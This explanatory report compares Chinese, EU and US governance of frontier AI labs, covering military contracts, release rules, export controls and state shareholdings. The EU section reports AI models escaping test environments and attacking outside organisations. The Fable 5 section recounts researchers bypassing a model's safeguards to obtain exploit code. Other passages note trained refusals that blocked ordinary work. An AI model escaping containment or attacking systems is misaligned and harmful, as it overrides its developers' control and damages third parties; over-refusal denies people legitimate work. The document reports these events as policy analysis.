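# How China, Europe and the United States govern frontier AI labs, and whether a lab can refuse the state

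## What does it mean for an AI lab to refuse a government?

In February 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a national security risk. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War.) A few dozen companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI models. Governments regulate these companies, buy from them, and sometimes want things the companies would rather not provide. Whether a company can refuse, and what happens if it does, depends on the country and also a good deal on what the government asked for.

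### What a lab sells, and how it can limit use

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Mistral, the leading French lab, says its Large 4 model has one trillion weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access. Customers send requests to the model, which runs on the lab's servers or a cloud partner's, and receive answers. Other labs publish the weights for download. Anyone can then run such an open-weights model without the developer's help, and the developer cannot take it back. Mistral released Large 4 this way on 29 October 2026, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). It pitched the model to businesses worried about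 losing access to closed AI, according to Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026).

A lab can set contractual limits on what customers do with its model, usually through its usage policy. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that technology suppliers routinely restrict use by country, industry or age. But a contract only works if the customer keeps to it, or if the lab finds out when the customer doesn't.

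The lab can also train the model to refuse certain requests. That limit stays in the weights until someone who holds them trains it out. But trained refusals are imprecise. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, says that Claude's refusal to handle the word "pathogen" interfered with work at the US Centers for Disease Control, and it thinks the Pentagon has a legitimate worry that a built-in refusal could block something it needs to do.

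Finally, a lab can control access to its model. If the model runs only on servers the lab oversees, the lab can screen requests with classifiers (smaller programs that flag forbidden uses), update the model, or cut the customer off.

OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon combines all of these, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes some of the contract. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" but forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, which is a narrower promise than a flat ban. OpenAI says the model stays in the cloud, and a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy on the device itself. The company is therefore relying on its control of access for a limit that the contract wording doesn't set. This is OpenAI's own account, and it chose the excerpts. Its control of access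 has also weakened since, because a presidential memo in June 2026 barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying, without government approval, a model that US forces depend on, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

According to UnHerd, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that when the Pentagon buys a Boeing plane, Boeing doesn't get to say where to fly it. The comparison fits open-weight models fairly well, since the buyer has the weights and the developer is no longer involved. A model that the developer still runs and updates is closer to a chartered plane with the maker's crew on board. Understandably, a military would dislike that arrangement, and the developer might think it has a say in how the model is used.

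### Why governments want these models

CEPA, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a linguist at the National Security Agency who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. Such linguists are rare, so the agency has to save them for important targets. This scarcity is inconvenient for intelligence agencies, but it also limits surveillance without any law having to do so. A model that handles every dialect at once removes that limit, and listening to one more person then takes almost no extra effort. Models have a similar effect on targeting, because they can sift imagery, intercepts and battlefield reports faster than any staff of analysts, and they shape the list of options that a commander sees.

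Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, says the US military already used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. Enriquez and Chen (2026), in *The Logic of Access in US Digital Policy and Diplomacy*, say Claude played a key role in planning the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the first strikes on Iran.

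As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American labs and a changing group of dozens in China, where the main ones are Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. The Chinese labs trail by some months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap may reach nine months. Europe has Mistral, which says in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it recently raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. It also says that its Large 4 model beats any open-weights model from the US or Europe, a comparison that excludes closed American models and Chinese open ones.

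### Five demands

Refusing a government may carry little risk for a lab or get it into serious trouble, depending on the demand, so it helps to consider the demands separately.

1. To sell at all. The government wants to be a customer and the lab declines. This can be very quiet. OpenAI says that it originally stayed out of classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready, and there is no sign that the government made it pay for that.

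2. To sell without use limits. The government will buy, but only with an "any lawful use" term, a contract clause that lets it use the model for everything the law permits, whatever the developer's usage policy says. Anthropic turned this one down. Officials told Axios' *AI+ Government* that the military cannot work if it has to litigate individual uses with a supplier. There is a constitutional version of the argument too, which Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* sets out: firms may generally choose their terms of sale, but the public has given the state its monopoly on violence, and only the democratic process decides how to use it. Amodei's reply is that the law has not caught up. US agencies can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. If he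 is right about that, "lawful" is a much looser limit than it sounds.

3. To hand over user data. This covers conversations, account records and customer lists. The precedents come from older industries. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government compel telecoms providers to help it target foreigners abroad. In 2021 the Commerce Department pressed the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC into giving up information on its customers, with an implied threat of legal compulsion behind the request, as Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, recounts.

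4. To delay or withdraw a release. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and developers in India lost access overnight. OpenAI accepted a government-supervised rollout of its GPT-5.6, which Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine*, treats as part of the same expansion of oversight.

5. To alter a model or surrender its weights. Here the government wants the product itself changed or handed over. Apple faced a demand of this kind in 2016, when the Justice Department tried to force it to break into an iPhone that had belonged to one of the San Bernardino attackers. Enriquez and Chen note that the government had already made 63 similar attempts.

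A demand to sell a model without use limits can become a demand to alter it. If the limits exist only on paper, the lab only has to remove a clause. If the lab has trained them into the model, removing them takes engineering work and perhaps the lab's cooperation. Amodei says that the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to force the removal of Anthropic's safeguards. A demand to surrender the weights adds almost nothing if the lab already publishes them, because the government can download them like anyone else.

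### What the state can do about it

A state can buy from an AI lab, regulate it, compel it or punish it. Buying includes choosing a rival's product or walking away from a deal. Regulating means setting rules for a whole class of companies, whether or not they deal with the government. Compelling means using a compulsory power, which is a legal power to make a particular company act, supply goods or hand over data against its will. The extreme form is requisition, in which a state takes or commands private goods or services, usually in an emergency and with compensation. Punishing means harming the company outside the deal because it refused.

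In an August 2026 ruling on Anthropic's case, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, distinguished between the government choosing not to buy a company's product and punishing the company. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Pentagon may reject Claude because of its restrictions, but it may not bar military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

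In practice the categories are hard to tell apart, partly because governments don't label their measures as punishment. The export controls of June 2026 are formally regulation, but they applied to two models from one company that was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. They also came soon after an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that critics call them a licensing system by another name. Classifying such a case requires judging the government's motive, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

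### Five tests of autonomy

How free is a lab to refuse, then? Five things seem to matter most.

According to CEPA, American firms may resist government requests or attach conditions, while Chinese firms legally cannot. This simplifies a large body of Chinese law, and a legal duty doesn't show how often it is enforced. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, so, as Constantin observes, a European lab that refused an army would have to rely on its contract and would have no regulator to appeal to.

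By refusing the Pentagon, Anthropic risked losing a contract worth $200 million. The company says it had already given up more than that to cut off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so it could presumably survive the loss. But Hegseth also appeared to threaten to bar every Pentagon supplier from doing any business with Anthropic. Chatham House called this a potential "death sentence" for a company that depends on Amazon for cloud storage and Nvidia for chips. These threats differ so much in severity that it makes little sense to discuss the consequences of refusal without saying which one is meant.

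In the United States, an independent court can sometimes stop the state. Judge Lin rejected the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026), but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse still described a rehearing by the full court as likely but not settled (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). A court's speed matters as well as its independence, because a company can lose the customer long before it wins its case.

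A state with influence inside a company, through shares, a board seat or, in China, a party organisation on the premises, may settle a disagreement before anyone outside hears of it. A country with no public refusals may therefore have willing labs, or labs that lose every argument in private, and outsiders can't tell which. State influence inside companies also extends beyond China. Chen (2026), at the research institute Data & Society, describes the US government acquiring equity stakes in key firms along the AI supply chain.

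A lab's ability to refuse depends partly on whether the state can do without it and whether the lab can leave. When the dispute began, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems. By September the Pentagon's chief technology officer was saying that about 90% of the classified AI workload had moved elsewhere. Whatever leverage Anthropic had from being irreplaceable lasted about half a year. Being irreplaceable also gives the state a reason to compel the lab. Amodei complained that the Pentagon was threatening to call Claude both a security risk and essential to national security. Those descriptions contradict each other, but the Pentagon could still make both threats, and a lab the military barely used would probably have faced neither.

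### Why the usual three-way scheme is not enough

Most comparisons of the three systems start from *Digital Empires*, a 2023 book by Columbia law professor Anu Bradford. In *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, an essay drawn from the book, Bradford calls the American approach market-driven because it trusts companies to innovate and gives government a small role. She calls China's approach state-driven because it aims for technological dominance and party control over what citizens say and see. She calls the EU's approach rights-driven because it puts fundamental rights and a fair marketplace first.

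Bradford's scheme mainly describes how governments regulate what companies do to the public, through privacy law, antitrust and rules on online speech. She doesn't use it to forecast that an American lab will refuse and lose a customer, that a Chinese lab will never refuse, or that a European lab will refuse and the law will protect it, and the scheme wasn't built for such forecasts. A government that wants the technology for its own army or intelligence service is in a different position from one regulating companies, and the EU's decision to leave military systems out of its AI Act suggests that European governments see it that way too.

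The American label is the hardest to defend. Huq, a law professor at Chicago, argues that Washington has subsidised and steered its technology industry for decades, and that interests explain its conduct better than ideas do. He also thinks the gap between American and European regulation is exaggerated, though he accepts that China's state-driven model is distinctive. Enriquez and Chen conclude that Washington wants to bind its technology companies at home while freeing them from regulation abroad. Huq concedes that Bradford is describing central tendencies, which a few counterexamples can't refute. However, central tendencies are little help to a company trying to predict what will happen to it next month.

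Bradford has partly changed her own view. In a 2025 reply to reviewers, also titled *Digital Empires*, she writes that she never predicted the scale of political change in the United States, and she takes seriously a reviewer's argument that Washington is now copying parts of the Chinese model. She also worries that the EU is losing confidence in its own model.

Even corrected labels would leave a problem, because labs in the same country get different results. In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both negotiating with the Pentagon and said they opposed mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI got a contract after accepting "all lawful purposes", with its limits written around existing law. Anthropic wanted to keep its two exceptions and received the designation.

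## What must a lab do before and after it releases a model?

Governments most routinely direct AI labs through rules on selling models to the public, which have little to do with military or intelligence work. China requires a lab to get approval before it launches a model. The European Union lets the lab launch and can act against it afterwards. The United States has no federal licence for AI models, but in June 2026 the government forced a model off the market three days after its release.

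Suppose a lab has just finished training a new model. Training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the model is very good at finding security flaws in software, and the lab wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot while keeping the weights to itself. This is roughly what the lab faces in each place:

| | China | European Union | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Safety test results and a registration file | Notice that the model is above a size threshold | Nothing compulsory; the government asks for up to 30 days' early access |
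| Who tests it | The lab, then officials | The lab, usually with outside evaluators; the Commission can test later | The lab, plus government agencies if the lab agrees |
| Who can block it | The internet regulator, before launch | The European Commission, after launch | The Commerce Department, if export controls reach the model |
| Largest fine | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None under the executive order; up to $1 million per criminal breach of export controls |
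| Where to appeal | Administrative review, then Chinese courts | EU courts in Luxembourg | Mostly the Commerce Department itself |

### China: approval first

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the internet regulator) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not research, internal company use or services offered only abroad. A lab has to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means any chatbot for the general public.

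The lab does the first round of testing itself. The method comes from a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 and that later became a national standard. It lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion, discrimination and leaking personal data. The 2024 version requires the lab to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. The lab must also write at least 2,000 test questions and draw 1,000 of them, and the model must answer 90% of those acceptably.

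Two further tests cover refusals. The model must decline at least 95% of a set of questions it should decline, and may decline no more than 5% of a second set, which covers China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. A lab therefore has to train its model to give acceptable answers about politics, which is harder than training it to refuse whenever the subject comes up.

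The lab then sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its training-data rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials review the file and pass it to the national office. Officials also question the model themselves. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, July 2024) describes a company in Hangzhou that failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked its peers what had gone wrong, and passed on the second attempt after months. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that the published pass marks don't fully determine the outcome.

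Outsiders can't calculate how often registration delays or stops a model, because the CAC publishes the services it has registered but not applications, refusals or waiting times. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot to a limited group in March 2023 and opened it to everyone at the end of August, when the first approvals came through. Part of that wait was for the rules themselves, which only took effect in the middle of August. The CAC's list had reached 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, so registration isn't effectively a ban. Its effect on a model that gets through is much harder to see, because the lab makes the changes before anyone outside can compare versions.

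After launch, the lab remains responsible for what the model produces. The interim measures require it to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that would undermine state power or national unity. If it finds illegal content, it must stop the output, retrain the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against people who use the service to break the law. Officials can inspect the lab, which must then give them technical help and explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

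Since September 2025, labelling rules have required AI-generated content to carry a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The lab may leave off the first label if a user asks, but it must then keep a record of that user for at least six months.

The penalties mostly come from other laws. China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. Its new article on AI is mostly a statement of policy that promises support for research and computing power, along with closer risk monitoring. The changes to fines are more concrete. In the worst cases, the authorities can fine a company up to 10 million yuan for failing to deal with prohibited content. They can also suspend its business or close its app, and a large lab has far more to fear from a suspension than from the fine.

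A lab that thinks the CAC has treated it unfairly can in principle ask for administrative review and then sue, but no major lab appears to have done so publicly. China also has no general AI law to give the system a firmer legal basis. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan, and the "interim" measures still regulate the labs.

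The measures regulate services, so it is less clear how they apply to a lab that only publishes weights than to one that runs a chatbot. A Chinese company that builds an app on someone else's registered model usually goes through a lighter local registration. The imagined lab can't use that process because it wants to run the chatbot itself.

### Europe: launch first, answer for it later

A lab doesn't need approval to release a model in the EU, but the AI Act sets duties for general-purpose AI models, its category for models that can do many kinds of task. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and they cover any lab that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the lab is based. The lab must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Labs that release weights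 under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties.

The imagined model also falls into a stricter tier. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The lab can argue that its model doesn't carry such risk, but the Commission decides. The lab must test a model in this tier, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. All of these requirements apply even if the lab publishes the model's weights.

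Those duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025. A lab that signs gets a recognised way to show that it complies. Under the safety chapter, it writes a framework for handling risk and gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model around the time of release. It also brings in outside evaluators unless it has a good reason not to. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a major disruption of critical infrastructure.

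OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. None of the big Chinese labs was on the first list of signatories. A lab that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to prove that it does.

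For a year after the duties began, the Commission could do little about a lab that ignored them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and test a model itself or through experts. It can also ask a lab to fix a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a lab that ignores it or refuses access for testing. The Commission must hear the lab's side before fining it, and the EU's courts can cancel or reduce the fine.

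The digital omnibus, a package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU technology law, left the duties on general-purpose models on their original schedule. The Commission wanted to postpone the duties on AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The EU's AI rules soon faced their first enforcement test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the AI Office began asking both labs about the incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and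 on whether they had affected anyone in the EU.

In the latest news, from 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings as early as that month, or else in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So as of that date, there was no formal investigation of either company and no finding against them.

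If proceedings do open, the labs have a decent argument. Lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and as Stanciuc notes, both incidents happened during tests. However, the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The labs didn't intend to test in those conditions, and the Act's definition seems to be meant for planned trials, but the companies that the agents broke into were real. The Commission's apparent alternative is to treat the breakouts as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would avoid arguing about what kind of test it was. That theory would be stronger for any model that was already on sale in Europe.

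If the labs won on this point, European supervision would have a large gap, because some of the worst accidents may happen before release. If the Commission won, Europe would supervise much of a lab's internal work, including work done in California.

### The United States: a voluntary framework and an order

American federal law doesn't require the imagined lab to file anything before release. The federal government instead has Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, and a framework under it that the public has never seen. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still couldn't find out which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops a lab from sharing its model with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before release,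 according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Under the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a lab can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the lab and the government choose together. The public may wait longer than those 30 days. The period was reportedly 90 days in earlier drafts. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the final figure as a compromise between the administration's security officials and its opponents of regulation.

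A model that is very good at finding software flaws presumably counts as "covered". But the order doesn't define the term, and there is no published threshold for a lab to check against.

The obvious weakness for the government is that a lab can stay out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join, or if 30 days were too short to find the dangers. It also cites a precedent in which OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a federal standards agency access to major new models before and after release.

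One clause in the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. Critics have quoted this clause a lot since June, but it limits only what that section authorises and doesn't rule out licensing under other powers. Another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers alone, so the Commerce Department kept whatever power over exports it already had, and the government used the export powers on 12 June. A third says that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a lab can't sue the government for breaking the spirit of the order. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) had argued on 8 June that the order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

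Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got round Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

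On 12 June, the Commerce Department notified Anthropic by letter that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had put both models under export controls, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

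The two sides disagree about what led to the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In his account, a trusted partner showed that Fable's guardrails could fail in a way that would help someone operate a cyber weapon. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. An unnamed official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

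Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic believed the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests in which several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

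Anthropic has the stronger technical case so far, because it published tests and the government published nothing, although Anthropic was testing its own product. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. It wasn't absurd for an official to impose controls after hearing that those safeguards had failed somewhere and having only hours to decide. It is harder to explain why the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities.

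The legal basis is also questionable, although Rozenshtein thinks it is more plausible than the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Export law covers "technology" as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

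Export controls are hard to apply to a chatbot because its users never receive the weights, and the controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law didn't cover it. The government could argue that some of a chatbot's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, however, most such answers don't exist yet, and the Commerce Department itself holds that "potential access" is not a release. The essay adds that a control category for model weights would have been a more natural route, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule creating it in May 2025.

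Anthropic complied the same evening and negotiated, so it never got a ruling on any of this. A lawsuit would have been hard, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. A company can still appeal within the Commerce Department or bring a constitutional claim, but both take much longer than a commercial AI lab can comfortably keep its best model switched off.

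On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported, Lutnick tied the decision to an agreement that included proactive work on security problems. In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside them, and a significant allocation of computing power. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but after losing its two best models for almost three weeks, Anthropic ended up offering roughly what the government requests in its "voluntary" order.

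OpenAI limited a release at the government's request without needing a letter. On 26 June, it announced GPT-5.6 with a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The framework meant to govern this process was not finished until August.

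The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that this amounts to licensing. No single step is a licence, it says, but a government that punishes one lab for declining a request has made the next request hard to decline. The think tank consistently opposes the administration, and it can't show that OpenAI acted out of fear. OpenAI may have thought the request was reasonable, but the argument doesn't depend on its motive. Altman said publicly that he disliked the restriction, and accepted it anyway. The Center also concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way, and that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model.

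The White House has since met its 1 August deadline for the framework but wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, in The Information, reports that the administration still declined to produce the key ones in November. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, have also begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). If that is accurate, the staff who judge whether a model is safe now have closer ties to the officials who decide whether the administration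 favours its developer.

### American states fill in some of the rules

Some US states have set out in law what a lab must do, but Congress has not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report an incident within 72 hours and face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

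These laws require disclosure and audits, so the imagined lab would publish its framework and release the model without waiting for permission. A $1 million fine is very little for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the laws probably work more through embarrassment and the evidence they create for later lawsuits than through fines.

State rules for AI labs may not last in their present form. A federal order of December 2025 directs the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that she considers unconstitutional, and makes some federal funding depend on what states do (Orrick, *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2025). The administration has opposed these public rules while running a secret federal process.

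### Published rules and official discretion

The EU relies most on published rules. A lab can read the Act and the code, work out which tier it is in, and challenge a fine in court. The Commission still has plenty of discretion over which labs to investigate and what counts as adequate safety work. The dispute over test-environment breakouts also shows that the rules have gaps, although all sides are arguing about the same published text.

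China's requirements are precise in some places and vague in others. Its testing standard is more specific than anything in the EU's code and even sets the number of test questions. But labs must also uphold core socialist values, and officials can reinterpret that duty from year to year to suit their needs. A lab can apparently meet the numerical requirements and still fail.

Of the three, the US federal government relies most on discretion. An American lab can't look up whether the framework covers its model, what the government will test for, or what would trigger an export order.

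There is a case for leaving this to officials' discretion, because models' hacking abilities change faster than legislatures can write rules, and a published test of those abilities might help attackers as well as developers. Discretion is also faster. The American government acted three days after Fable's release, while the Commission is still reading replies about incidents that the labs disclosed in the summer. If the danger had been as bad as Sacks described, a response on the European timetable would have come too late.

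The main parties agree more than one might expect that the state should have this power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, based on third-party assessment and with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Both object that the government acted without a stated standard and that no court was likely to review the decision in time.

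The consequences of refusing depend heavily on the procedure. Meta refused to sign the European code and kept its right to sell models in Europe, because the code was only one way to meet duties that the Act imposes. A Chinese lab that rejects the CAC's changes can't launch its chatbot, and the public may never learn of the disagreement. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and by that evening was under an order it had to obey.

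## How do governments influence labs from the inside?

A government with enough influence inside a lab may never have to give it an order. The government can own shares in the company, have its own people there, control the computing power the lab trains on, or be a customer the lab depends on.

### Shares and votes

*Built and Owned* (2026), by WireScreen, a company that traces Chinese corporate ownership, followed the shareholders of five leading Chinese start-ups back through funds and partnerships in August 2026. It left out the big technology groups that also build frontier models, such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

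| Lab | Founders' holding | State holding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% | 0.28%, through a national AI fund |
| Moonshot | 51.8% | 18.1%, spread over eighteen government bodies |
| Zhipu | 30.2%, held by eight shareholders who act together | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | 22.7% of the shares, but 72.1% of the votes when it listed in January | No figure |
| StepFun | No current figure | Shanghai state investors joined in January; no figure yet |

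The figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot are look-through percentages, which come from multiplying holdings along a chain. If a city owns 20% of a fund and the fund owns 10% of a lab, the city's look-through stake in the lab is 2%. That is the city's share of the lab's value, but not of its votes, because the fund's manager normally casts the votes for the whole 10%. The city may effectively direct all of those votes if it set up the fund and picked the manager, but may have no say if it only invested.

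The eighteen government bodies hold their stakes in Moonshot indirectly, since none is among its thirteen direct shareholders. The largest of these stakes, 7.4%, belongs to the national pension reserve, and the other holders include Shenzhen's finance bureau and the city government of Yangzhou. Even voting together, the eighteen couldn't outvote a founder with a majority or reach the one-third that can block major decisions under Chinese company law. The percentages cover only the Chinese operating company. Several of the labs have had a parent company registered abroad, and Chinese filings don't show who owns the parent.

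The state's tiny stake in DeepSeek is harder to explain. In the company's June 2026 funding round, the commercial investors reportedly took shares without votes and agreed not to sell for five years, which left the national AI fund as the only outsider with a vote. The fund can't outvote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, so its vote presumably matters for some other reason, perhaps because it gives the fund a place at shareholder meetings.

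The state can also take a special management share, or golden share, which is a small holding with special rights. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) says that the holding is often just 1% and can bring a veto over investment plans and executive appointments. The party proposed these shares for state media companies in 2013 and later extended them to private platforms. A fund controlled by the internet regulator has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. At ByteDance, a state-backed company took 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and gained the right to name one of its three directors.

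These shares are hard to count because company registers show the stake but usually not the rights that come with it. Ownership tables can miss them altogether. Cheng and Lim find average state ownership of 6.17% across fifteen companies that the government has named as AI "national champions", and none in Alibaba Cloud or Tencent. But their table generally covers parent companies, so it omits the regulator's stakes in subsidiaries.

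A golden share's veto lets the state block a company's actions, so it would work well for delaying a model's release. It is less useful for making a lab hand over data or build a military version of its model, although a state-appointed director would at least learn early that the lab was reluctant.

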